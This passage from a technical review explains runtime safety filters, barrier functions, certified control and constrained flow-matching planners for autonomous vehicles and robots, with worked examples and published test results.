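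This record shows that a filter can work for years in service and keep its users' trust, but it is weaker evidence about learned planners. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning and supervises a human pilot. The task also suits a filter unusually well, because the ground stays where the map shows it and the air above is usually empty, whereas a car has no direction that is reliably free.

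### A following distance with stated assumptions

Road traffic needs a rule about what other people might do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They aim for a car that never causes a crash, rather than one that is never in a crash, since a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from driving into it. They turn five common-sense rules into mathematics, beginning with "Do not hit someone from behind."

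For two cars travelling in the same direction, the worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is still accelerating. The rear car's speed is v₁ and the front car's v₂. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it accelerates by at most a, and then brakes at b₁ or harder. The front car brakes at b₂ at most. The minimum safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

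or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² behind and 8 m/s² ahead, this gives

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has to make the "proper response" defined in RSS. During the response time it may accelerate by no more than a, and then it has to brake at b₁ or harder until the gap is safe again. If it is already stationary, it has to stay there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always responds this way never hits the car in front. Each dangerous period starts from a gap that was just safe, and the formula already covers the worst case that can follow. *Slow Down, Move Over*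 (2023) gives formal proofs of the distance rules for traffic in the same direction and in opposite directions.

The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b₂. A designer can guard against this by assuming a higher value, but this increases the required gap, to 45.4 metres at 10 m/s². If the front car could stop instantly, as it nearly does when it hits something, the gap would have to be 65.4 metres. With cars five metres long, a lane that carries about 1,590 cars an hour at the original distance would carry about 1,020 at that gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these assumed values, because the choice determines how much risk road users accept to keep traffic moving.

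The proper response can cause a crash. Suppose a human driver is following 15 metres behind the self-driving car, with both travelling at 20 m/s, and takes one second to react before braking at 8 m/s². If the filter brakes the self-driving car at 8 m/s², the driver hits it at a relative speed of 8 m/s (29 km/h). If it brakes at 4 m/s², the driver stops in time. A road filter therefore has good reason to act early and gently, whereas Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to avoid annoying the pilot. But earlier predictions are less certain, so acting on them produces more false alarms.

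RSS also relies on the gap and speeds that the perception system reports. If the true gap is 38 metres but the system reports 42, RSS can calculate the required distance correctly and still allow the car to follow too closely.

### Correcting the command as little as possible

A Simplex filter makes an all-or-nothing choice between two controllers. A control barrier function allows a filter to adjust the planner's command gradually instead. The designer defines a margin h that is zero or positive when the machine is safe, and the filter enforces

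dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number the designer chooses. Far from danger, h is large and may shrink quickly. Close to danger it may shrink only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all. If the machine starts with a positive margin and always meets the condition, the margin never falls below zero. Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the planner's:

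minimise (u − u_plan)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

For the car behind the bus, a suitable margin is the distance left over after braking, h = D − v²/(2B). If u is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − vu/B, and the condition becomes

u ≤ B(αh/v − 1)

The table shows the result at four distances when the planner's proposed acceleration is 1 m/s². The speed is 13.9 m/s in every row, B is 6 m/s² and α is 0.5 per second.

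| Distance to the bus | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed | Acceleration after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 43.9 m | 3.5 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 23.9 m | −0.8 m/s² | −0.8 m/s² |
| 25 m | 8.9 m | −4.1 m/s² | −4.1 m/s² |
| 16.1 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

With these settings, the filter starts to change the command at about 49 metres. With α at 2 per second, it would start at about 24 metres and brake much more abruptly.

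Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter based on this theory on a modified F-16. At every moment, it simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and calculates how close that would bring the aircraft to a limit. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, where λ = e^(−βh) for h ≥ 0

The number β sets how early the blending begins. The pilot has almost full control far from the limits and none at h = 0. Blending needs much less computation for a system as complicated as an aircraft, but it doesn't guarantee the smallest correction.

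In September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits in 14 test scenarios over five flights. The aircraft stayed between the 18,700-foot floor and the 22,700-foot ceiling and kept out of the forbidden airspace. It exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the actuators, which move the control surfaces, behaved in a more complicated way than the filter's model of them. The filter also became active earlier than it needed to, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards the floor. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less control near the limits, but chose not to.

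No learned controller flew in these tests. The results are still relevant because the mathematics applies to commands from any source, but 14 scenarios provide little evidence about rare failures. Developers can also apply barrier conditions while a transport model is still generating a plan, which the next section covers.

### Restricting what a learning agent can try

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, so during training it will also try dangerous ones unless something prevents it. A shield removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, described a version with a formal proof in 2018. It repeats three steps:

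1. A model monitor compares the machine's last movement with the equations of motion used in the proof.
2. If they agree, the agent can choose only actions that a second monitor accepts as safe.
3. If they disagree, the agent can choose any action.

For a car approaching an obstacle, the second monitor applies essentially the same inequality as the filter in the bus example, with an allowance for disturbances. Fulton and Platzer include every disturbance within stated bounds, however unlikely, because an event with a 5% chance will probably happen on a long drive. If the equations are accurate, the agent never reaches an unsafe state, even if it has learned badly.

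Once the equations are wrong, the proof no longer shows which actions are safe, so the third step is less reckless than it looks. If ice limits the car's braking to 3 m/s² instead of 6, it needs 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h instead of 16. The model monitor can detect this only after the car starts slowing less than predicted, which may be too late. In a refined version, the agent earns a reward for returning to conditions that fit the equations. This worked quickly in experiments, but it isn't guaranteed to work. A carmaker would probably switch to a fallback controller once the monitor detects the mismatch, but the ice would lengthen that controller's stopping distance too.

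### Evidence that a small program can check

All these filters need the positions of surrounding objects, which on the road usually come from a neural network. Jackson and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for a conventional monitor to be simple enough to verify while also avoiding unnecessary interventions and preventing crashes in a wide range of conditions. In snow, for example, lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) picks up reflections from snowflakes. A simple monitor either brakes for snow or ignores scattered reflections and may miss a motorcycle. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle is likely to be too complex to verify.

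Their solution, certified control, relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Along with each proposed action, the planner has to supply a certificate, a package of sensor readings which show that the action is safe. The sensor signs its readings digitally, so the planner can select from them but can't invent any. For driving straight ahead, a small checker confirms three things about the lidar points in the certificate:

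- Every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance.
- The points extend across the whole width and height of the lane.
- The gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

If a laser pulse has travelled beyond the stopping distance, nothing solid was in its way. An object that is both wider and taller than the permitted gaps therefore can't be within the stopping distance.

Jackson and colleagues built the system on a one-tenth-scale car and used confetti to simulate snow. The planner removed the confetti from its certificates, and the checker accepted them when the road ahead was clear. The researchers then altered the planner so that it also discarded reflections from plastic cables representing fallen branches. This left holes in the certificate, and the checker rejected it. The researchers proved the checker correct by hand. It has 32 lines of code, compared with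 2,162 for the controller that prepares the certificate. They report demonstrations rather than error rates, so the tests do not show how often a full-size car would stop unnecessarily.

The proof covers only what the certificate can express. The checker can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock, and it can miss an object that is tall but very thin. A bigger gap is that it can approve passing a school bus with its stop arm out, because the lidar points correctly show that the lane is clear. To certify that no stop arm is out, the checker would have to interpret camera images, which would add the kind of complexity that Jackson and colleagues wanted to keep out of it. A single network that turns images directly into a path doesn't produce a certificate, so developers would have to add software that selects the evidence.

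### A filter around three learned driving planners

Guan and colleagues list runtime safety assurance among the open challenges for planners trained end to end. In one of the larger tests, *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) puts the same filter around three such planners, TCP, UniAD and VAD, in the CARLA driving simulator, where the filter's interventions affect what happens next.

Argus extrapolates the planner's path and the movements of other road users three seconds ahead. It enlarges their outlines to allow for prediction errors and checks for collisions and missed stop signals. If enough of its recent checks find a hazard, or the car has stalled, a rule-based fallback takes over. The fallback steers around stationary obstacles and adjusts its speed to whatever is ahead. In the main setting, it gives control back once the planner's paths have shown no hazard for about a second.

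The table gives results for 220 short routes. Argus ran once with a scene description computed from camera images and once with exact information from the simulator.

| Planner | Routes completed without a violation: alone | Argus, cameras | Argus, exact information | Collisions per km: alone | Argus, cameras | Argus, exact information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
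| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% | 10.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

The Argus filter roughly halved collisions and more than doubled the share of successful routes. However, no planner completed any of 20 long routes without a violation, with or without Argus. These planners fail so often that a filter has many errors to correct, and a better planner would benefit less. A filter can even lower a strong system's score in ordinary scenes, as Jain and colleagues' free-distance limit did.

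Exact information eliminated the missed stop signals, so perception errors probably explain the ones that remained with cameras. About four collisions per kilometre still occurred with exact information. Wang and colleagues argue that, given accurate perception and dynamics, their fallback can't run into anything it is following. Some of the remaining collisions may be from the side or from behind, which that argument doesn't cover. The fallback's speed formula uses a braking value of 20 m/s², far more than an ordinary car can achieve, so the results may be better than they would be on a real road.

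Wang and colleagues count a takeover as necessary if it comes within the three seconds before a violation. By this measure, Argus took over before 94% of violations, but 36% of its takeovers were unnecessary. Enlarging the outlines of other road users makes Argus more cautious. In a test on ten routes, the UniAD planner completed four with no enlargement, six with moderate enlargement and two with large enlargement. Ten routes are too few for a precise estimate, but too much caution can reduce the number of routes completed. Checking can also be slow. It took about 4 milliseconds per path with exact information but 365 with cameras, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 5 metres.

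### When the checker shares the planner's errors

Waymo uses a filter in its commercial service. In an August 2026 account, Waymo describes an "independent onboard validation layer", an AI-based system that checks every path the planner proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo says the layer acts as a "hard backstop" if a path would break a limit or risk a collision.

Unlike fixed rules, a learned checker can learn to allow exceptions. A rule against entering the oncoming lane would leave the car stuck behind a double-parked van, and a rule against passing a red light would make it disobey a police officer who waves it through. But a learned checker is hard to verify, and it may make the same mistakes as the planner if the two learned from similar data or use the same scene description.

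A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that the planner proposes a dangerous path, and c the share of those paths that result from an error the checker shares, so that it always approves them. Let m be the chance that it misses any of the others. The chance that a dangerous path gets through is

p[c + (1 − c)m]

Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous path in one situation out of 10,000, and the checker misses 1% of dangerous paths when it doesn't share the planner's errors. If they share no errors, one dangerous path gets through per million situations. If a fifth of the dangerous paths come from errors the checker shares, it misses all of those, and one dangerous path gets through per 48,000 situations. Catching all the others would improve this only to one per 50,000. A different sensor or a separately trained detector would then help far more than a better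 checker.

In its December 2025 account, Waymo also calls the validation layer separate, but says that the decoder that generates the car's paths also produces signals for validating them. Like the object list, these signals come from the model that the layer is checking. The layer may have other inputs that Waymo doesn't describe, and it can still catch many errors that arise after the shared stages. But if those stages fail to detect a stop arm, the planner and the validation layer could both miss it.

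Waymo already had this layer when its car drove past the school bus in Austin in January 2026. Neither account explains whether the layer covers stop arms or how it uses a remote assistant's answer. If it treated the assistant's "No" as a fact about the scene, there would have been no reason for it to block the path.

Engineers can measure how independent a checker is of the planner. They can collect dangerous paths that the planner proposed in simulation and on the road, construct others for similar scenes, and compare how often the checker approves each kind. If it approves the planner's paths much more often, the checker and planner probably share errors. Waymo's accounts don't give either approval rate, or how often the layer rejects safe paths.

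## Constraining a plan while it is being generated

A safety filter acts on a finished plan or command. Transport models, such as Alpamayo's decoder, build their plans gradually, so software can also correct a plan before it is complete. Researchers have built similar planners for robot arms and walking robots.

### From random numbers to a finished plan

Alpamayo's plans consist of 64 pairs of acceleration and curvature, or 128 numbers. A transport model for such plans first draws 128 random numbers, written X(0). It then moves all of them at once according to

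dX/dt = v(X, t)

Here t is generation time, which runs from 0 to 1, and v is the velocity field, a neural network that gives the direction and speed at which any partly generated plan moves. The camera images are also inputs to v, so the same draw leads to different plans on different streets. The finished plan is X(1).

Developers usually train v by flow matching. They blend a recorded plan P with a random draw Z to get (1 − t)Z + tP. Moving from Z to P in a straight line in one unit of time takes a velocity of P − Z, so they train the network to output P − Z when its input is the blend. Many pairs of Z and P give almost the same blend, so the network learns the average of their velocities. If half the recorded drivers passed a bin on the left and half on the right, v at first points between the two, and turns towards one side only as the plan takes shape.

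Diffusion models are closely related. Developers add noise to recorded plans and train a network to remove it. To generate a plan, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually adding some new noise at each step.

One draw gives one plan, and all the possible draws together give a distribution of plans. If ρ is the probability density of half-formed plans at time t, it follows the continuity equation

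∂ρ/∂t + ∇·(ρv) = 0

The second term is the net rate at which probability flows out of a small region. The equation conserves probability, so the amount in a region changes only when some flows across its boundary, and the total is always 1. If 3% of draws lead into the oncoming lane and a developer blocks that lane, those draws still have to lead somewhere, and many of the resulting plans may end up close together along the lane's edge.

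### Where software can intervene

The first opportunity is the random draw that starts the generation. Dai and colleagues point out that an operator can store the draw, replay the generation later and measure how unusual the draw was. If its 128 numbers come from a standard normal distribution, their squares add up to 128 on average, and to more than 200 only about once in 20,000 draws. An operator could flag plans for inspection when the sum exceeds 200. But a typical draw can also lead to a dangerous plan if the velocity field is wrong, so it is only weak evidence of safety.

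Developers can also change the velocity field, either in training or by adding a correction while the model runs. Training usually makes infeasible plans rarer without ruling them out. A planner that makes ten plans a second, 99.9% of them feasible, still produces an infeasible one every 100 seconds on average. *PolyFlow* (2026) goes further for convex regions with flat sides. A straight line between two points in a convex region stays inside it, and so does an average of steps that stay inside. If the draws and the recorded plans all lie in the region, the averaged velocity field therefore keeps every step inside. The space around an obstacle isn't convex, so the argument doesn't cover it directly. For road driving, *GuideFlow* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) enforces explicit constraints during generation and makes the aggressiveness of the driving an adjustable input.

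Guidance is a weaker kind of correction. It pushes half-formed plans towards safer ones, but the push competes with the learned velocity and may lose. In a robot navigation test, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Flow Matching*, found that 10.4% of guided plans avoided the obstacles, against 10.6% from an ordinary diffusion planner. (The first author is Xiaobing Dai, a roboticist, and not Tinglong Dai, the operations researcher cited above.)

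Software can also check the intermediate states, although early ones are mostly noise, so a violation there means little. Finally, it can wait for the endpoint, generating several plans and discarding the infeasible ones, but this is slow when few are feasible. In the same navigation test, 11% of plans from an ordinary flow model were safe, so a planner would need about 40 draws for a 99% chance of at least one safe plan. Alternatively, the software can project the endpoint onto the feasible set, replacing the plan with the nearest one that meets the constraints.

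### A limit that holds in theory and breaks in practice

Suppose a plan is a single number x, the position in metres where the car will stop, and x must not exceed 10. Generation starts from a draw of 0 and the velocity field is always 12, so after one unit of generation time the plan is to stop at 12 metres, 2 metres past the limit.

A developer could limit the speed of the flow to 5(10 − x). This is a barrier condition of the kind used in safety filters, with a margin of 10 − x. The flow moves at 12 until x reaches 7.6, then slows as the margin shrinks, and ends at about 9.6 metres. It could not cross 10 however long it ran, because the permitted speed falls to zero there.

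A computer can't follow the flow continuously, so it calculates a speed, holds it for a short step and then calculates the next one. The table shows the same rule with four steps of 0.25.

| Step | Position before | Speed limit | Speed used | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 50 | 12 | 3 m |
| 2 | 3 m | 35 | 12 | 6 m |
| 3 | 6 m | 20 | 12 | 9 m |
| 4 | 9 m | 5 | 5 | 10.25 m |

At 9 metres, a speed of 5 is safe only if it starts to fall immediately. The computer instead holds that speed for a step of 0.25, which moves the plan 1.25 metres when only 1 metre was left. With this rule, the plan can overshoot if a step is longer than 0.2. Ten steps of 0.1 end at 9.8 metres, within the limit, but each step requires another run of the neural network, so developers want as few steps as possible.

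*Exact-Safe MPPI* (2026) reports the same problem in another type of planner, which samples and compares possible commands. Its safety proof applies to continuous time, so a large enough time step can take the machine out of the safe region. In the experiments, shortening the steps to two milliseconds kept the executed paths inside that region.

### Generation time is not driving time

The speed of 12 in this example is how fast a proposed stopping position changes while the computer generates the plan, not the speed of the car, which could be parked. Driving time runs along the plan from its first waypoint, or position on the path, to its last. Generation time runs from random numbers to the finished plan, often in a fraction of a second. All the waypoints exist from the start of generation, at random positions, and they move together. Halfway through generation, the model has a rough version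 of the whole drive rather than a finished first half.

A hard constraint has to hold at every moment of driving time in the finished plan, but a half-formed plan can pass through a wall without harming anybody because the vehicle never drives it. Developers can therefore choose when during generation to apply the constraint, and the choice matters a great deal.

### SafeFlow: correcting from start to finish

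Xiaobing Dai's team published SafeFlow in April 2025. It adds a correction u to the velocity field throughout generation:

dX/dt = v(X, t) + u

Let h be the margin of one waypoint, positive outside the obstacles and negative inside them. SafeFlow uses the smallest correction that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −φh

An ordinary barrier condition keeps a machine safe if it starts safe, but random waypoints often start inside an obstacle, where h is negative. For those waypoints, the condition forces h to rise, and because φ grows without limit as t approaches 1, they must all leave the obstacles by the end. Xiaobing Dai and colleagues prove that every finished plan is then safe at every waypoint, regardless of where the random waypoints started. The proof assumes continuous time and a smooth formula for h. A computer stops after a finite number of steps, before φ becomes infinite, so the theorem doesn't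 guarantee that the computed plan is safe.

In 1,000 navigation trials, all of SafeFlow's plans were safe, compared with 11% from the same kind of model without the correction. The time per plan rose from 0.26 to 0.38 seconds. For a robot arm, the share of safe plans rose from 14% to 100%, and the time per plan rose from about 5 seconds to about 15.

### Local traps and drift

Correcting a plan from the start of generation can damage it. Suppose two neighbouring waypoints start at random positions on opposite sides of an obstacle. The learned flow would normally bring them together, but the barrier keeps each one on its own side. If they are still apart when generation ends, the finished path contains a jump. Yang, Jang and Han (2025) call this a local trap in *SafeFlowMatcher* and count one whenever the gap between neighbouring waypoints exceeds a set distance.

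A trapped plan may pass the barrier test because every waypoint is outside the obstacle, even though the line between two of them runs through it. Smooth plans should also be checked between waypoints. At 50 km/h, waypoints a tenth of a second apart are 1.4 metres apart, which is enough room for a pedestrian to stand between two clear waypoints. Developers can enlarge the pedestrian's outline to account for the car's size and the waypoint spacing.

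The second kind of damage is drift, where the corrected plans differ from those the model learned to produce. During training, the network received only blends of random draws and recorded plans. A correction halfway through generation makes it continue from a different kind of input, and errors can then spread to parts of the path that were never near an obstacle. Yang and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of plans with and without safety corrections as 0.229 for SafeDiffuser, an earlier method that applies barriers at every step of a diffusion model, and 0.097 for a flow model treated the same way. In both, some of the drift was outside the stretch where the original path had broken a constraint.

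### SafeFlowMatcher: generating first, correcting afterwards

SafeFlowMatcher, which the same team published in September 2025, first generates a complete path without any constraint, usually in a single step. A second phase then corrects this path. Neighbouring waypoints are already close together by then, so they tend to receive similar corrections. This phase multiplies the learned velocity by 2(1 − t), so the flow can refine the path early on but fades out towards the end. A barrier condition, loose at first and strict later, moves each unsafe waypoint out of the obstacles. The drift fell to 0.061, and nearly all of what remained was in the stretch that needed correcting.

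In a maze with two obstacles absent from the training data, all 100 paths were safe and none had a trap. When the researchers applied the barriers from the start of generation, between 12% and 100% of the flow model's paths had traps, depending on how strict the barrier was. For SafeDiffuser, the range was 69% to 100%.

The proof again assumes continuous time. It shows that once the condition is strict, an unsafe waypoint needs at most

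s^(1−p) / (ε(1 − p))

units of generation time to become safe, where s is its shortfall from the required margin and p and ε are settings chosen by the designer. For the maze, the listed settings are p = 0.9 and ε = 0.5. A shortfall of 0.1 could then take almost 16 units, but the whole phase lasts only one. The software may scale time differently from the formula, since the paths did end up safe. Still, with the published settings the theorem doesn't explain the result, and a safety case would have to close that gap.

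The second phase took 256 steps in the main test, and each path took about 1.2 seconds. With eight steps, that time fell to 0.042 seconds and there were still no traps. With four, it fell to 0.023 seconds, but 17% of the paths had traps, mostly small oscillations at the edge of an obstacle that didn't stop the path from reaching its goal. These times rely on a formula that works for at most two constraints per waypoint. With more constraints, the planner has to use a numerical solver, which took 0.315 seconds for eight steps.

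### ASAP: correcting each finite step

*ASAP* (Huang, Yue and colleagues, November 2026) directly addresses the overshoot in the stopping example. It starts from a MeanFlow model, which learns the average velocity over a whole interval of generation time, so it can produce a plan in one long step. After each step, ASAP measures how far the proposed plan is outside the safe region and moves it back by that distance along the shortest route. In the stopping example, the fourth step would propose 12 metres and ASAP would move the plan back to 10. When generation takes several steps, ASAP allows violations early on but reduces the allowed amount to zero by the last step.

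The proof covers any number of steps, including one, which is an advance over the continuous-time proofs. When Huang and colleagues allowed three older methods only one correction step in the maze, all three broke the constraints. SafeFlowMatcher had the smallest average violation, 0.05, compared with 0.57 and 0.71 for the other two.

The proof needs a signed distance function, a formula for the exact distance from any point to the edge of the safe region. The function must also have a definite slope at every point the model proposes, but in the exact middle of an obstacle, two edges are equally close and the shortest way out is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues suggest choosing either. They also provide a version with an extra margin for errors in the distance, which had no violations when they added noise. *Learning Safe Flow Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (2026)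 deals with constraints that have no distance function. In these cases, software can answer only yes or no to a proposed robot position, so a barrier method has no direction in which to push.

Another limitation is that ASAP corrects each waypoint separately and leaves dynamic consistency, or whether the machine can physically follow the path, to future work. A plan can therefore be impossible to drive even if every position in it is safe. For example, if waypoints are a tenth of a second apart and ASAP moves one of them half a metre sideways, the car would need a sideways speed of 5 m/s to reach it.

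ASAP took 0.06 seconds per path in the maze. In a test with a real robot arm, it planned how to hand over an ice cream past a juicer in 0.04 seconds, without a violation in 20 trials. (The researchers took the juicer away for runs that might have hit it, and measured the distance to a digital model instead.)

### How the three compare

| | SafeFlow | SafeFlowMatcher | ASAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it intervenes | Velocity field, throughout generation | A second phase, after a complete first draft | The result of each step |
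| What it proves | Every waypoint is safe at the end | Unsafe waypoints become safe within a bounded time | Every waypoint is safe after any number of steps |
| Main assumptions | Continuous time, smooth margin | Continuous time, smooth margin, suitable settings | Exact distance with a definite slope |
| Unsafe plans in navigation tests | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 10 |
| Highest failure rate compatible with this (95% confidence) | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
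| Time per plan | 0.38 s | 0.042 s with eight correction steps | 0.06 s with one step |

The tests differ in their tasks and software, so the times are only roughly comparable. ASAP has the most useful proof but the least test evidence, so confidence in it depends on whether its assumptions hold on a real machine.

Developers' comparisons of their own methods with others need some caution, because each team ran its competitors' methods itself, on its own task. Huang and colleagues measured 15.5 seconds per maze path for SafeFlowMatcher, about 250 times as long as for ASAP, but they ran SafeFlowMatcher with 256 correction steps. Yang and colleagues had already shown that 16 steps produced safe paths without traps in about 0.6 seconds, using a solver and the same model of graphics card, so ASAP is probably closer to ten times as fast. The results for SafeDiffuser vary even more. Xiaobing Dai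 and colleagues found that only 5% to 16% of its navigation plans were safe, while it met the constraints almost perfectly in the other two teams' maze tests.

ASAP's results also bear on whether to intervene during generation at all. With a single step, ASAP is mathematically identical to projecting the endpoint, so its maze results are results for endpoint projection. Intermediate corrections can matter only with several steps. In a block-stacking task with four steps, ASAP scored 1.75, compared with 1.15 for projecting only the endpoint and 1.45 for enforcing the full constraint at every step. Each score is an average over 20 trials with a wide spread. ASAP's advantage over endpoint projection is probably real, but its advantage over full enforcement could be chance. Early corrections may help because the model can adapt the rest of the plan to them, provided they are gentle enough not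 to cause traps.

In *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics*, Jang, Ancha and Han (2026) describe a planner that generates the path in order, so each generation step corresponds to a movement of the machine. The barrier therefore has to apply only to the movement the machine is about to make. They report faster planning and better safety than existing methods in navigation, racing and locomotion, with a competitive rate of reaching the goal. Two of them had previously worked on SafeFlowMatcher.

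### Whether deterministic flows are easier to assure

Tinglong Dai and colleagues recommend flow models for safety-critical work because all the randomness is in the initial random draw. The same draw, with the same inputs and numerical method, always produces the same plan, so investigators can replay it. In their view, a diffusion model that adds randomness at every step is harder to trace, and it is harder to certify that each of its plans meets the constraints.

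A flow model has a modest advantage over a diffusion model in replay. Anyone who stores the seed, the number from which a computer normally generates its random numbers, can replay a diffusion model too. But for a plan of 128 numbers, an investigator has to examine only 128 random inputs with a flow model, compared with almost 33,000 for a diffusion model that makes a new draw at each of 256 steps. It is also easier to change the flow model's draw slightly and see how the plan responds. Even a flow model needs a complete record of how it ran, including the number of steps, because the same draw in the stopping example led to 10.25 metres in four steps and 9.8 metres in ten.

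They also argue that operational constraints must hold along the entire trajectory, whereas the intermediate states of a diffusion model need not be meaningful. This confuses time along the trajectory with time in the generation process. The constraints apply to the trajectory the machine follows, and the intermediate states of most flow models are also partly noise.

The experiments give little evidence that determinism itself makes constraints easier to enforce. Xiaobing Dai and colleagues also applied their barrier to a diffusion model, and all 1,000 of its plans were safe in both tasks. The diffusion model was slower, taking 0.54 seconds per navigation plan against 0.38 for the flow model. Yang and colleagues tested the same trained diffusion model with randomness switched off and on. The table shows how many of 100 maze paths had traps when barriers applied from the start of generation.

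| Type of barrier | Flow | Diffusion, deterministic | Diffusion, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict throughout | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Relaxed | 12 | 96 | 86 |
| Tightening over time | 41 | 90 | 65 |

The deterministic diffusion model had more traps than the random one, perhaps because fresh noise can free a trapped waypoint. The flow model did much better than both with two of the barriers. Its determinism can't be the reason, because the deterministic diffusion model did worst.

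Tinglong Dai and colleagues concede much of this. They present flow models as a design pattern and do not claim that these models perform better. They note that diffusion models also have a deterministic form, and that determinism alone doesn't make a plan safe or certifiable. If the constraints are wrong, a deterministic system can spread the error faster. Safety still depends on correct constraints, stable numerical steps, robustness to shift and a monitor with a fallback. Their remaining argument is that flows are a convenient place to attach controls. Speed is probably a better reason to choose flows than determinism.

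### Choices that a flow can't make gradually

A smooth flow maps similar draws to similar plans. If some draws lead to a path on the left of a bin and others to a path on the right, some draws between them must lead to a path through the bin. Training can make these draws very rare but can't eliminate them, because a smooth flow can't split the set of possible plans in two. Projection then has to move these plans out of the middle of the obstacle, where the shortest way out is ambiguous and neighbouring waypoints may go to opposite sides. Software can choose the side separately, before the flow starts. The space that remains on one side often has a simpler shape, which makes the constraint easier to enforce.

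Many industrial decisions consist almost entirely of such choices. Suppose a warehouse has two vans that hold ten pallets each, and three orders of six pallets that it can't split. A continuous model might assign one order to each van and divide the third between them, since the orders total 18 pallets and the vans hold 20. Rounding this to the nearest whole-number plan puts the third order entirely in one van, but either van would then have 12 pallets and be overloaded. The warehouse needs a third van or a second trip, which no small correction to the original plan would reveal.

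Integer optimisation searches only among plans in which each order goes to exactly one van. For routing, assignment and similar problems, Tinglong Dai and colleagues therefore propose using a generative model to produce possible plans and a separate optimisation step to enforce the whole-number constraints before any plan is carried out. They would log every plan that this step has to repair and treat frequent repairs as a warning.

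## Monitoring in operation and handing over control

A runtime monitor is software that watches a system in operation and raises an alarm when a stated condition occurs. It can respond to earlier signs of trouble than a safety filter, which steps in when a proposed action would break a rule. For example, if software has to repair a growing share of a warehouse's plans, something has probably changed, even though every repaired plan meets the constraints. These earlier signs are weaker evidence, so many of the monitor's alarms will be false.

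### Signs of trouble before a violation

One obvious way to monitor a planner is to check for inputs unlike its training data. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested a common measure of this on VAD, one of the planners in the Argus experiment. They recorded the network's internal features on training scenes, compressed them to 128 numbers per scene, and fitted a statistical model of how common each combination of numbers is. The rarer a new scene's combination, the higher its score. They checked whether scenes where VAD planned badly scored higher than scenes where it planned well. A plan counted as bad if it strayed more than 2 metres from the human driver's path on average, or if it hit somebody the human avoided. Given one scene with a bad plan and one with a good plan, the score from the front-camera features was higher for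 the bad one 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

The same method did better on a network that draws lane maps, where the best features scored 73%. Unfamiliar input may therefore be a better sign of perception errors than of planning errors. Planners often fail in scenes they perceive well. According to *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), the planner DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user before 95.9% of its collisions in a set of simulated crash tests.

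Disagreement among models is another sign that a situation is unfamiliar. Engineers train several copies of a network from different random starting points, run them on the same scene and measure how far apart their answers are. Suppose five copies predict that a cyclist will be 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 metres ahead in two seconds. For a cyclist towing a trailer, they predict 6, 9, 10, 12 and 13 metres. The average is 10 metres both times, but the standard deviation rises from 0.16 to 2.7 metres. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) combines such a group of networks with a fallback controller for unfamiliar situations. This check can miss errors because copies trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

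A monitor based on prediction error needs only one model. The model, a neural network, predicts what should happen next, and the monitor compares the prediction with the next sensor readings. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) does this with a description of the objects around a robot. If the gripper rises and the cup stays on the table, the error jumps, but only after the robot has failed to pick up the cup.

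Tinglong Dai and colleagues also list shrinking safety margins and repeated corrections. In the earlier following-distance example, the rear car needed a gap of 40.4 metres. If the gap is 60 metres and closing by 5 metres a second, it will reach that minimum in about four seconds, although no rule is broken yet. Suppose also that a safety filter normally corrects 2 commands in 1,000. If corrections are independent, only about one in 900 stretches of 1,000 commands would contain eight or more by chance. These two signals are easier to interpret than a feature score because they come directly from a written rule.

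### Error bounds from held-out data

Somebody has to decide how high a score must be to count as an alarm. Conformal prediction sets such limits using data that the model did not train on. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, use it to bound errors in the predicted paths of pedestrians:

1. Set aside k recordings that played no part in training.
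2. Run the prediction model on each one and measure the distance between the predicted and true positions.
3. Sort the k errors from smallest to largest.
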